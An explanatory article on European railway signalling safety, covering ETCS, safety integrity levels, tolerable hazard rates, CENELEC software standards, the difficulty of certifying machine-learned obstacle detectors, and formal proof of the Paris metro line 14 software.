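# Railway safety integrity levels and the certification of machine-learned components

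## What does railway signalling do, and who approves it?

Railway signalling is the equipment and rules that control where trains may go and how fast, so that they do not collide or run over wrongly set points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other). In Europe, each safety function gets a target failure rate and a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of rigour. Engineers must follow a prescribed process to develop its software, and an assessor from outside the project examines the result. These requirements were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. A driverless train on open track also needs software that detects people and obstacles in sensor data. Engineers train this software on examples, and how it could meet the requirements is still in dispute.

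Trains need signalling because they cannot steer around a train on the same track and they stop slowly, since steel wheels grip steel rails weakly. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so a train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop. A car braking ten times as hard from the same speed needs about 140 m. On a curve, at night or in fog, a train driver often cannot see 1.4 km ahead. Railways therefore divide the line into sections, called blocks, and in the basic arrangement let only one train at a time into each, rather than relying on drivers' sight to keep trains apart.

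### One train through a junction

Suppose a passenger train is about to leave a main line for a branch, on a route with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the common European system for protecting trains. A signaller in a control centre requests the route onto the branch from the interlocking. According to the European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS*, the interlocking monitors signals and points and prevents two incompatible routes from existing at once. It checks that the track sections on the route are empty, moves the points towards the branch and confirms that they have locked there. Until it releases the route, no train can get permission to cross the junction on a conflicting path.

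The interlocking uses train detection to determine which sections are empty. A common form is the track circuit, in which a current runs through the two rails of a section to a relay. When a train enters, its wheels and axles short the circuit and the relay drops. Other lines use axle counters, which compare the number of axles entering a section with the number leaving.

Once the route is locked, a trackside computer called the radio block centre combines the state of the route with the position the train has reported by radio. It then sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. On board, an odometer measures distance and speed, typically from wheel rotation and radar. Balises, which are passive track beacons powered by the passing train's antenna, supply fixed reference positions. In a function called automatic train protection, the on-board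 computer uses the distance left to run and the train's braking performance to calculate the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time, and it applies the brakes if the driver exceeds that speed.

The example describes ETCS Level 2. Slides from the IET, a professional body for engineers, compare it with Level 1. At Level 1, balises transmit the information and drivers still need lineside signals. Level 2 uses continuous radio contact, and the signals are optional. Equipment on the ground detects trains at both levels.

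Where a computer drives the train, it is separate from the automatic train protection system. The ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation* assigns safety supervision of the train's movement to ETCS, the protection system, while the automatic operation system follows the timetable and is meant to save energy. A fault in the driving software may make the train late or waste power, but the protection system should still brake the train before the end of its movement authority.

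No part of this chain is designed to detect a fallen tree. The interlocking uses information about trains, points and signals, so it can give a train permission to proceed even when a tree blocks the track. Conventional railways rely on the driver to deal with that hazard.

### Failing safe, and failing otherwise

Signalling engineers try to make their equipment fail-safe. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch printing of the European standard for signalling electronics, defines this as the ability to enter or stay in a safe state when the equipment fails. On a railway, the safe state is usually a stopped train. In a track circuit, for example, a power failure or broken wire makes the relay drop just as a train would, so the section counts as occupied and traffic stops.

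Stopping a train is usually safe, but not always. A burning train should not stop in a tunnel if it can get out, and passengers who sit too long in a stalled train may climb down onto the track. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, lists both fires and self-evacuation among the matters that a driverless railway has to plan for.

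Fail-safe design can also fail. Two trains collided near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., in 2009, killing nine people. US investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that separates trains, according to *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The transit agency switched off automatic driving after the crash and restored it only in the past two years, although its chief executive said automatic driving had nothing to do with the accident.

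Railway engineers sort failures by cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance, as when a relay contact burns out. Engineers can observe thousands of relays, estimate how many fail per hour of service, and use that rate in calculations. They can also fit two relays, since both are unlikely to burn out in the same hour. A systematic failure comes from a mistake. If an engineer leaves a pair of conflicting routes out of an interlocking's tables, the interlocking will allow both routes at once whenever a signaller requests them, and a second computer with the same tables will make the same error. NEN counts mistakes in design, installation, operation and maintenance as systematic, so a maintenance fault like the one at Fort Totten is included. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, systematic or physical, makes several channels fail that engineers had treated as independent.

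Software does not wear out, so its own failures are systematic. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the current European standard for railway software, states that "there is no known way to prove the absence of faults" in reasonably complex software of this kind. The regime therefore handles software through rules on how people write, check and test it, and uses calculated failure rates mainly for hardware.

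### Grades of automation

Railways use a grade of automation (GoA), on a scale from 0 to 4, to describe how much of the work a machine does. The scale comes from an international standard for urban lines, and main-line engineers have adopted it. The table condenses the version that the Office of Rail and Road reproduces.

| Grade | Name | Route, spacing and speed | Starting and braking | Obstacles and people on the track | Emergencies |
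|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | On-sight | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 1 | Non-automated | System; speed only partly supervised | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 2 | Semi-automated | System | System, with a driver responsible | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 3 | Driverless | System | System | System | Staff on board |
| GoA 4 | Unattended | System | System | System | System, control-centre staff, or both |

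*Automated metros*, a page by UITP, the international public transport association, gives a tram in street traffic as an example of GoA 0. The important step for perception is from GoA 2 to GoA 3. At GoA 2 a computer may start and stop the train, but a person in the cab still watches the line. At GoA 3 the system watches the line, though an attendant on board may still look after the doors and take charge in an emergency.

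Driverless metros made that step decades ago with little or no machine perception, by keeping people and objects off the track. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe dedicated routes behind barriers and cite the Nuremberg underground, which had by then run driverless trains for over a decade without an accident and with more than 99% punctuality. In stations, platform doors help keep people and objects off the track. Under the British guidance, a GoA 4 train may not leave an unprotected platform until the system has checked the whole length of the gap beside the train and the track ahead. With platform barriers, the check beside the train covers only the space between train and barrier. The guidance calls for forward obstacle detection on the running line only "where necessary for safety" and so far as is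 reasonably practicable. Where a railway fits it, the detection range must increase with the train's speed, and after a stop an authorised person must record the cause before the train moves again.

An open main line has level crossings, nearby trees, and long stretches with weak fencing or none. Fisher and colleagues point out that people and animals may cross the track and storms may blow trees onto it, so one of the driver's main tasks is to watch the line and brake if necessary. Drivers also notice damaged track, failed equipment and dangerous weather. The Office of Rail and Road expects any technology that replaces people to perform at least as well as they do.

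Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that automating a road vehicle should be much harder than automating a train on fixed rails, because roads have so many obstacles. He is surely right about a metro in a tunnel, though a train on an open line has less of an advantage. It meets fewer obstacles than a car, but it cannot steer around them. At main-line speed it has to start braking a kilometre or more away, when a person on the track is a few pixels in a camera image.

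A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, such as the type of track, the range of weather and the top speed. Road regulators already write such limits into law. The 2020 United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping, for example, covered only roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic, at up to 60 km/h. A metro can fence its track, which keeps most of the hard cases out of its ODD. The ODD for an existing main line has to include them unless the railway is willing to rebuild the line.

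### What a learned component is

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from written instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and other companies, identifies this as the main difference from conventional code. Its survey of the railway found no machine learning in the automatic metros of the time. The engineers expected to need it for trains in an open environment, where obstacle detection is mandatory.

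To build an obstacle detector, engineers first collect a training set of pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an image of the track and uᵢ is its label, the correct answer, such as "person" or "clear". They then choose a family of functions h_θ, typically a neural network, where θ is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training searches for values of θ that make the outputs h_θ(xᵢ) match the labels uᵢ as closely as possible. Delseny and colleagues consider the reasonable first step towards certification to be a system whose training ends before the train enters service and whose parameters then stay fixed.

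The result can be wrong because no function in the chosen family fits the task well, or because the search may have stopped before finding the best one available. The training set is also only a sample of what the train will meet. This matters a lot on a railway, where hours of ordinary footage show nothing on the track.

Such a detector can fail to report an obstacle that is there (a missed detection) or report one that is not (a false alarm). Most detectors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the train brakes. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and a train that often brakes hard for no reason is impractical to run.

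A false alarm from the detector errs on the safe side, like a track circuit that shows an empty section as occupied. A track circuit is built so that it normally fails this way, but a learned detector has no such tendency. When it misses a person, it outputs "clear", just as it does when the line is clear. The miss is also systematic in the railway sense, because a detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer for the same image. Engineers still describe misses with a probability because they cannot list in advance the images that will cause them.

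### Who approves it, and under which standards

Approval depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For signalling electronics, the safety case must cover quality management, safety management and the technical evidence for the design. A supplier can write a generic case for a product once, and each project then adds a specific case for its own installation.

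The supplier designs the equipment. The infrastructure manager runs the track and its signalling, and the train operator runs the trains. An independent safety assessor judges whether the system meets its safety requirements. The assessor can work for the supplier or the railway, but must not belong to the project team or report to the project manager. The national safety authority (in Britain, the Office of Rail and Road) authorises operation. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) drafts the technical specifications that the European Commission turns into law, and authorises vehicles that will run in more than one member state. ERA also issues the ETCS specifications jointly with groups of suppliers and railways. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) carries their names alongside ERA's.

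CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes the family of standards that these parties use. This family is the railway counterpart of EN 61508, the general European standard for functional safety.

- **EN 50126** sets out the life cycle, twelve phases from concept to decommissioning, and is independent of the technology used, as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2024), its latest amendment, confirms.
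- **EN 50129** covers safety-related signalling electronics and the safety case; CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) is the new edition, and national versions of the 2018 text may stand until 31 May 2029.
- **EN 50716** covers software, both for signalling and on board trains, and in 2023 replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657.

Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716. Readers will still see references to the older standard, EN 50128, for some time, because engineers who wrote about machine learning on railways before late 2023, including Delseny and colleagues, assessed it against that standard.

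## What does a safety integrity level mean?

To assign a safety integrity level, engineers identify a hazard, decide how much risk from it is acceptable, express that as a rate per hour, divide the rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, and use a table to find the level for each function's share. For software, the level prescribes only working methods, and engineers still disagree about whether those methods achieve the rate associated with that level.

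### Three ways to accept a risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets the rules for the early decisions. The full process applies when a railway or manufacturer, known as the proposer, makes a significant change. The proposer judges significance by the worst credible consequence of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. Small changes add up, so the latest in a series may count as significant even if none of the earlier ones did.

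A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. The proposer's team has to list every hazard it can reasonably foresee. NEN, whose text is that of EN 50129, recommends first using checklists to draw on past experience, then using brainstorming and what-if studies to work by deduction. It warns that a list of hundreds of hazards is usually a sign of a badly run study. What counts as a hazard depends on where the team draws the boundary of its system. For the whole signalling system, the hazard might be that a train gets permission to enter an occupied section. For the supplier of a track circuit, the hazard is that the circuit reports an occupied section as empty, which is one cause of the larger hazard.

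The proposer must then show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and may choose among three principles for doing so. The assessment body that checks the work may not impose a particular principle.

The simplest way to show that a risk is acceptable is to follow a code of practice, a widely recognised set of railway rules that covers the hazard in question. If the proposer applies the code correctly, the risk is legally acceptable and needs no further analysis. The proposer can also show that the new system is at least as safe as a reference system already in use. The reference system must have a proven safety record, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions.

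Where neither principle covers a hazard, the proposer has to estimate the risk explicitly from how often the hazard is likely to occur and how bad the consequences would be. The estimate may be in numbers or in words. It must be robust enough that a minor change in the assumptions would not produce very different safety requirements.

All three principles are harder to apply to a train that detects obstacles by machine learning than to a new track circuit. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) found no generally accepted rules for safety-critical learned systems. They considered driverless metros a poor reference because metros run in a protected environment.

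### Setting the rate

A tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest hourly rate at which a given hazard is allowed to occur. The railway sets THRs for each application or agrees on them with the supplier. EN 50129 contains no such rates.

For electrical and electronic systems, EU law sets two reference values, called harmonised design targets. If the failure of a function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects a large number of people and kills several, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If it could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. Once the proposer has shown that the function meets its target, nobody can demand a further reduction of that risk, provided the regulation's other conditions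 are met.

At a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single unit running day and night would fail dangerously on average once in about 114,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 units, each working 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate 5 × 10⁷ hours annually and have a dangerous failure on average about every 20 years.

The targets apply to failures of individual functions. They do not set a safety level for a whole national railway or cover purely mechanical equipment. The European Commission earlier called such values "risk acceptance criteria" but renamed them to distinguish them from the acceptance of overall risk. The targets are also the strictest that a member state can normally require before recognising another member state's approval, although a state may notify a stricter national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety.

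A proposer may use a looser target if a barrier outside the system gives the same protection. Suppose a function's failure could cause a catastrophic accident, but an independent barrier prevents the accident nine times out of ten. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ then gives the same accident rate as 10⁻⁹ without the barrier. For example, Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) counts automatic train protection as an independent barrier against overspeeding when setting SILs for automatic train operation functions whose failure could kill many people.

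These rules may change. ERA began preparing a review of the EU's common safety methods in 2025 (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025, *CSM Review vision document*).

### Dividing the rate and reading off the level

A hazard often has several possible causes, each in a different function, so engineers divide the tolerable hazard rate among the functions. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which determines its SIL. The table gives the bands in EN 50129, with the rates converted into the average time between failures for one unit running continuously.

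| Level | Tolerable failures per hour, per function | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| Basic integrity | above 10⁻⁵ | under 11 years |

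These bands come from the 2018 edition. The foreword to the new edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), does not list the annex on SILs among the significant technical changes.

Take the hazard that a train gets permission to enter an occupied section, and suppose the railway has set a THR of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two functions can cause it. Train detection may report the section as empty when it is not, or the function that calculates movement authorities may extend one too far. Either failure is enough by itself, so the two rates add up:

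TFFR₁ + TFFR₂ ≤ THR = 10⁻⁸ per hour

An equal split leaves 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each function. The SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁹ up to, but not including, 10⁻⁸, so both functions need SIL 4. If only one function could cause the hazard, its limit would be the full 10⁻⁸, and it would need only SIL 3.

An equal split among ten such functions would give each exactly 10⁻⁹, the bottom of the SIL 4 band. An eleventh would push each share below the lowest rate in the table. NEN does not offer a SIL 5 for this case. Engineers must divide such a function into independent parts, or build it to SIL 4 and add another technical or operational measure to make up the difference.

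The table gives only rates of failure per hour. Other industries also use a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when it is needed. The standard's drafters left this measure out partly to avoid ambiguity and partly because most signalling functions work continuously, and they thought engineers could model the rest as if they did too. An obstacle detector is one of the functions that fit this approach poorly, since a missed detection is most naturally a failure on demand.

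CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) states that SILs apply only to electronic functions. A mechanical lock on a set of points has no SIL, and neither does a driver watching the line. When a computer takes over watching the line, engineers have to choose a SIL for a task that never had one.

### When both functions must fail

The calculation changes if the hazard arises only when two functions fail together. NEN gives the example of a level crossing, where the barriers and warning lights can each counteract the same hazard in a different way.

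Call the functions A and B, with failure rates λ_A and λ_B. When A fails, it takes some time T_A for the system or its staff to detect the fault and force a safe state. The hazard occurs if B fails within that time, which has a probability of about λ_B × T_A. This sequence therefore happens at a rate of λ_A × λ_B × T_A. The opposite order, with B failing first, adds λ_A × λ_B × T_B. The total is

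rate of joint failure ≈ λ_A × λ_B × (T_A + T_B)

or 2λ²T if the two are alike. The formula holds only if the rates are constant, if every dangerous first fault comes to light, and if λ × T is much smaller than 1.

Detection time matters as much as reliability here. NEN gives the example of a pair of units that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the system detects and neutralises a fault within an hour, the pair fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the fault stays hidden for 1,000 hours until maintenance staff find it, the rate is roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour, only about ten times lower than for one unit alone.

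For the earlier hazard, with its THR of 10⁻⁸ and a detection time of one hour, the formula allows each function to fail at a rate of √(10⁻⁸ / 2), or about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This rate is too high even for SIL 1, so on arithmetic alone, two functions of basic integrity could be enough, whereas each function needed SIL 4 when either could cause the hazard.

This large saving depends entirely on the assumption that A and B fail independently. If one in every hundred failures of A has a cause that also disables B, the two fail together about 7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour from such causes alone, which is seventy times the tolerable rate. The rate of such common-cause failures soon matters more than anything else in the calculation.

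NEN therefore requires engineers to prove independence before dividing a target this way. An analysis must rule out common causes of failure, both physical and systematic. Each function must be able to prevent the hazard without help from the other and without relying on its output, and the two must use different approaches or technology. The system must also detect a fault in either function quickly enough. These requirements exclude many pairs that look independent. For example, calculating a braking curve and commanding the brakes are separate functions, but neither protects the train without the other.

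The hardest part of proving that two functions are independent is ruling out shared human mistakes. Two teams may write separate programs from the same faulty requirement. If engineers give the two functions lower SILs, they must still carry out the shared work to the SIL of the original hazard. This work runs from risk analysis and requirements at the start to integration and validation at the end. Any component that compares the two functions' outputs also keeps the original SIL.

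Many signalling systems use two identical computers that must agree. Engineers may use the formula for the hardware, but both computers run the same program, so NEN requires the software in each to meet the SIL of the whole function.

### A rate for hardware, a process for software

The function that calculates movement authorities has a TFFR of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. To show that it meets this target, engineers list the ways each hardware component can fail dangerously, look up the failure rates, from field data if possible, and combine them. If the combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the hardware passes.

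That figure does not account for mistakes in the program. Once engineers have followed the methods prescribed for SIL 4, NEN allows them to leave out systematic failures when they show that the function achieves its TFFR. If a mistake made the program issue a wrong authority every month, the calculated rate would still be 2 × 10⁻⁹.

EN 50129 deliberately sets no rate for systematic failures, because quantifying them was considered infeasible. Instead, it groups methods, tools and techniques into levels that "are considered to provide an appropriate level of confidence". A function achieves its SIL only if it meets the calculated rate and also satisfies the conditions for quality management, safety management and technical safety. EU law similarly requires the proposer to meet the design target and to control systematic failures through processes "commensurate with" that target.

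For software alone, the integrity level governs only the development process. NEK (2023), the Norwegian printing of EN 50716, defines a software integrity level as a classification that determines which techniques and measures engineers must apply, with no reference to a failure rate. The required techniques are the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Moving a function from SIL 3 to SIL 4 therefore lowers its tolerable failure rate tenfold without changing the required software techniques.

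A good process also cannot make up for a bad specification. iESM's *AN9*, a guidance note on systematic failure, stresses that safety integrity depends fundamentally on correct safety requirements. A team could follow every method for SIL 4 and still faithfully implement a specification that overlooks a hazard.

### Does the process deliver the rate?

Buyers of a SIL 4 system nevertheless tend to expect that it will fail dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours, whatever the cause. Roger Short, a retired engineer, traces this expectation to expert opinion in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), a paper for a signalling engineers' conference. He writes that when railways adopted SILs, they had far too little operating experience to test whether the SIL 4 methods kept systematic failures down to the SIL 4 rate, and no accepted way to prove it by analysis. He cites Ibrahim Habli and colleagues,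 and Martyn Thomas, on the limits of what statistical testing and operating experience can demonstrate about very low failure rates.

Short also describes the standards as equivocal. They state that systematic failures cannot be quantified, yet they include a table that lists the methods against these failures beside a numerical rate, which encourages readers to apply the rate to systematic failures too. If systematic failures occur more often than the TFFR, the function misses its safety target, whatever the result of the hardware calculation.

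The drafters can answer that the table was never a prediction. NEN explains it as a way to balance the two kinds of effort, because it makes little sense to buy hardware that fails once in 100,000 years and run carelessly written software on it. Groups of experts set the levels, drawing on wider work in system safety, and the industry endorsed them in a public enquiry. This is a reasonable defence of the SIL as a rule for allocating effort, but it does not supply the missing evidence that a particular amount of effort produces a particular failure rate.

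Short looks for that evidence in service history. He accepts that nobody can predict the failure rate of a new program, but argues that engineers can measure it afterwards. A software fault stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and the failure then looks as random to the railway as a component burning out. Dividing failures by hours of service therefore gives a meaningful rate that covers both software and hardware failures.

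He collected published figures for SIL 4 equipment. On-board ETCS units contributed an estimated 3 × 10⁸ hours, and four families of electronic interlocking another 4.1 × 10⁸. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Since zero accidents would imply a rate of zero, he assumed one, which gives 1 / (7.1 × 10⁸), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. He treats this as a reasonable upper bound, but it is not a very confident one, since the usual 95% bound for zero events is about three times as high, at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

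SILs concern unsafe failures, however, and most of those cause no accident. Hardly any data on them are public. ERA's figures showed just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year in the EU from 2011 to 2015, but did not separate electronic equipment from the rest. Short knew first-hand of two or three in electronic systems. He therefore estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from data on trains passing signals at danger. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, about 500 potentially dangerous cases occurred for every accident. He assumed a range of 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, the band for SIL 2.

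The figure is an upper estimate, so it does not mean that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2. It is high partly because Short could count only part of the equipment in service. When he assumed twice as many interlocking hours, plus 25 remote units and 25 axle counter evaluators for each interlocking, the estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this a conjecture that needs more data. The borrowed ratio is also uncertain. A driver who passes a red signal is often already braking, whereas one with a false clear signal has no reason to slow down. If signalling failures are therefore more likely to lead to accidents, there are fewer failures per accident, and the true failure rate is lower than Short's estimate.

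The service record is good evidence that railways can build very safe electronic signalling, but weaker evidence for the SIL scale. Short included only SIL 4 systems, so his figures cannot show whether each step up the scale makes software ten times safer, or safer at all. Some of the interlockings were also older than the standards. Short counts them because the standards codified methods that the interlockings' designers already used, which seems fair. But this means the record comes from a particular engineering tradition, in which people write down the rules a system must follow and check the program against them, so a system built in another way would need its own record.

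## How does conventional software earn a safety integrity level?

Software earns a SIL when its developers follow the process that EN 50716 sets for that level and keep a written record that others can check. CENELEC lists 47 documents for this record, from a quality assurance plan to an assessment report, and highly recommends all of them at SIL 1 and above. The movement authority function from the earlier example, which needed SIL 4, shows how the process works.

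### From requirement to release

The work starts from the requirements for the whole signalling system, such as that no train may receive permission to enter an occupied section. A requirements manager turns this into a numbered requirement for the software, say R1: a movement authority must end before the first section that is occupied or contains unlocked points. At the same stage, a tester specifies the tests that the finished program must pass, including the input signals, their order, the expected outputs and the criteria for success.

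A designer then divides the software into components and defines how they exchange data. Each component has its own integrity level. If a diagnostic log shares a computer with the authority calculation, the log must also meet SIL 4, unless the designer can show that it cannot change the calculation's data or use up its processor time. The designer then describes each component in enough detail for a programmer to code it. To follow the coding standard, the programmer avoids features that make programs hard to check, such as recursion (a routine that calls itself) and unconditional jumps.

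Testing runs in the opposite order, from single components up to the complete program. The table follows R1 through both.

| Stage | What R1 becomes | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | The rule itself | The complete program, with simulated trains, in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Architecture and design | A component that receives the state of each section and returns the end of the authority | The component joined to its neighbours, then running on the real hardware |
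| Component design and code | A loop that steps along the route and stops at the first unsafe section | The component alone, for example with the third section occupied |

Engineers often draw the development process as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. A team may also work in repeated cycles, as long as the final documents are as complete as those from a single pass.

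At every stage, a verifier checks that the output fulfils the documents it came from. At the end, a validator judges whether the whole program meets its requirements and suits its intended use. The supplier may not release the program without the validator's authorisation. A component's designer or programmer may not be its tester, and neither may act as verifier or validator. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator may not report to the project manager. These rules are meant to keep one person's misunderstanding from passing through every check and to keep commercial pressure out of safety decisions.

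Traceability between the documents is mandatory for SIL 3 and SIL 4. The team must be able to trace R1 forward to the design, code and tests that cover it, and trace any piece of code back to the requirement behind it. According to LDRA's *RAMS (EN 50126, EN 50716, EN 50129)*, a guide from a maker of software testing tools, both directions are needed because forward tracing reveals requirements that nobody has implemented, but only backward tracing reveals code that no requirement called for. If the team cannot trace an item adequately, it must show that the item has no bearing on safety.

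### Choosing the techniques

The standard leaves the team some choice of method. An annex grades each technique for each integrity level, using five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mandatory | Use the technique |
| HR | Highly recommended | Use it, or record why an alternative will do |
| R | Recommended | Consider it as part of a package |
| - | No recommendation for or against | Nothing |
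| NR | Not recommended | Avoid it, or record the reason for using it |

An NR grade therefore strongly discourages a technique but does not ban it. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are graded NR at every SIL, as is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself around a failed part.

Several of the lists also name approved combinations of techniques. If the team uses one of these, along with any mandatory techniques, the assessor must accept the choice and consider only whether the team applied the techniques correctly. A team may propose a different combination, such as one that includes a new method, but must justify it in full, and the assessor may refuse it.

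For the architecture of the movement authority software, the team could take this approved combination for SIL 3 and SIL 4:

- Defensive programming. The program checks its own data for plausibility. If a train's reported position jumps 5 km in a second, the program rejects the report and issues no new authority.
- Diverse programming. Separate teams write two or more versions from one specification, and the system compares their results. If they disagree, it gives the safe output.
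- Fully defined interfaces. The designer specifies every value that can cross an interface, including what happens at and beyond the limits.
- Structured methodology. The team breaks the problem into manageable stages and uses precise notation for the processes and data flows.
- Error-detecting codes. Each message or stored value carries extra bits that reveal whether something has corrupted it.

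The last item is the team's choice from a list of four. The other three are assertions that stop the program when a stated condition fails, a record of permitted execution paths, and modelling.

Diverse programming looks like the strongest defence here against a programmer's mistake, but CENELEC acknowledges that in experiments different versions of a program "too often fail on the same inputs". It also acknowledges that nobody has an effective way to measure how diverse two versions are. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard also approves a second combination, which keeps the other four techniques but replaces diverse programming with another, such as fault detection or an analysis of the effects of software errors. Two SIL 4 products can therefore guard against the same mistake in quite different ways.

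At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the approved combinations for checking each component are dynamic testing and a measure of code coverage, together with either formal proof or static analysis. Static analysis examines the code without running it. It can find a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or code that the program can never reach. Dynamic testing runs the code on chosen inputs. Testers divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, try at least one from each class, and add cases at the boundaries between classes.

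Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the component contains this decision:

if the section is occupied OR its points are not locked, end the authority

Testing the decision once with an occupied section and once with a free section, with all points locked both times, exercises both outcomes and so achieves full branch coverage. But neither test would reveal that the programmer had read the lock status of the wrong set of points. Compound condition coverage exercises each condition separately, so it adds a test with a free section and unlocked points, which would expose the mistake.

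At component level, CENELEC advises branch coverage for SIL 3 and SIL 4, combined with coverage of either compound conditions or data flow. The alternative, covering every path through the code, is rarely feasible because thirty two-way decisions in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion.

Coverage measures only the code that exists, so if the programmer forgot about points altogether, the tests could exercise every line and still miss the omission. A test written from R1 would catch it, which is one reason to write tests from the requirements as well as from the code.

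### Tools and application data

A faulty tool can spoil correct work, so EN 50716 classifies the tools that engineers use by the harm they could do:

- A class T1 tool cannot contribute anything to the executable program. A text editor without code generation is an example.
- A class T2 tool can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one, as with a tool that measures test coverage.
- A class T3 tool produces output that can end up in the running program. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, belongs here.

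From SIL 1 upwards, the team must identify how its T2 and T3 tools could fail and how it would avoid or handle those failures. For a T3 tool, it also needs evidence that the output is correct or that any faults in it will be detected. This evidence can be a documented history of successful use, a validation of the tool, or a second tool of a different kind that repeats or checks the work. The team may use an untrusted compiler if it tests and analyses the compiled code thoroughly enough and does not recompile the software afterwards.

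A supplier can develop one generic interlocking program and configure it for each station with application data, such as the track layout and the permitted routes. A mistake in this data, such as failing to list two routes as conflicting, can be as dangerous as a mistake in the code.

Application data therefore has its own life cycle, with its own requirements, tests, verification and validation. Functional testing is mandatory at every level. One approved combination for SIL 3 and SIL 4 adds tabular specifications, checklists and formal design reviews. The designer must also keep program and data separate, so that engineers can update either one without changing the other, unless the interface between them changes.

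### Proving the software of Paris metro line 14

Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification for all possible inputs, whereas tests check only a sample of them. The B method, a well-known railway example, uses logic and set theory to develop software. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, traces its first industrial use to the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998.

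*The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes how the method works. Engineers first write an abstract model with variables, properties that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. They then add detail to the model in stages until a translator can turn it into code. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, which are logical statements that must be true if the model is correct. Proving them shows that the properties are consistent, that they hold at the start, and that every operation preserves them. Further proofs show that each more detailed version conforms to the one before.

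A toy version of R1 shows what such a proof involves. Let O be the set of occupied sections and A the set of sections ahead that trains have permission to enter. The property to preserve is that the two sets never overlap:

A ∩ O = ∅

One operation adds a section s to A, on condition that s is not in O. The proof obligation is then:

if A ∩ O = ∅ and s ∉ O, then (A ∪ {s}) ∩ O = ∅

This is true for every section on every possible layout. If the engineer forgets the condition on s, the statement is false and the proof fails, which exposes the mistake before anyone runs the program.

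*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B for line 14 and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada code. Nearly 30,000 proofs showed that the safety-critical code conformed to its formal specification, but they could not show that the specification was right or that the software would work with the rest of the metro. Engineers checked both points through functional validation, integration tests and tests on the line, which found no bugs in the proved software. No bug has appeared in service since. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) adds that the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

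Both accounts come from practitioners of the method, and no conventionally developed copy of the line 14 software exists for comparison. Still, finding no bugs in 86,000 lines during three rounds of testing and years of service is impressive. The result is also consistent with CENELEC's warning about proving software free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. EN 50716 therefore makes dynamic testing mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, even for components that engineers have proved.

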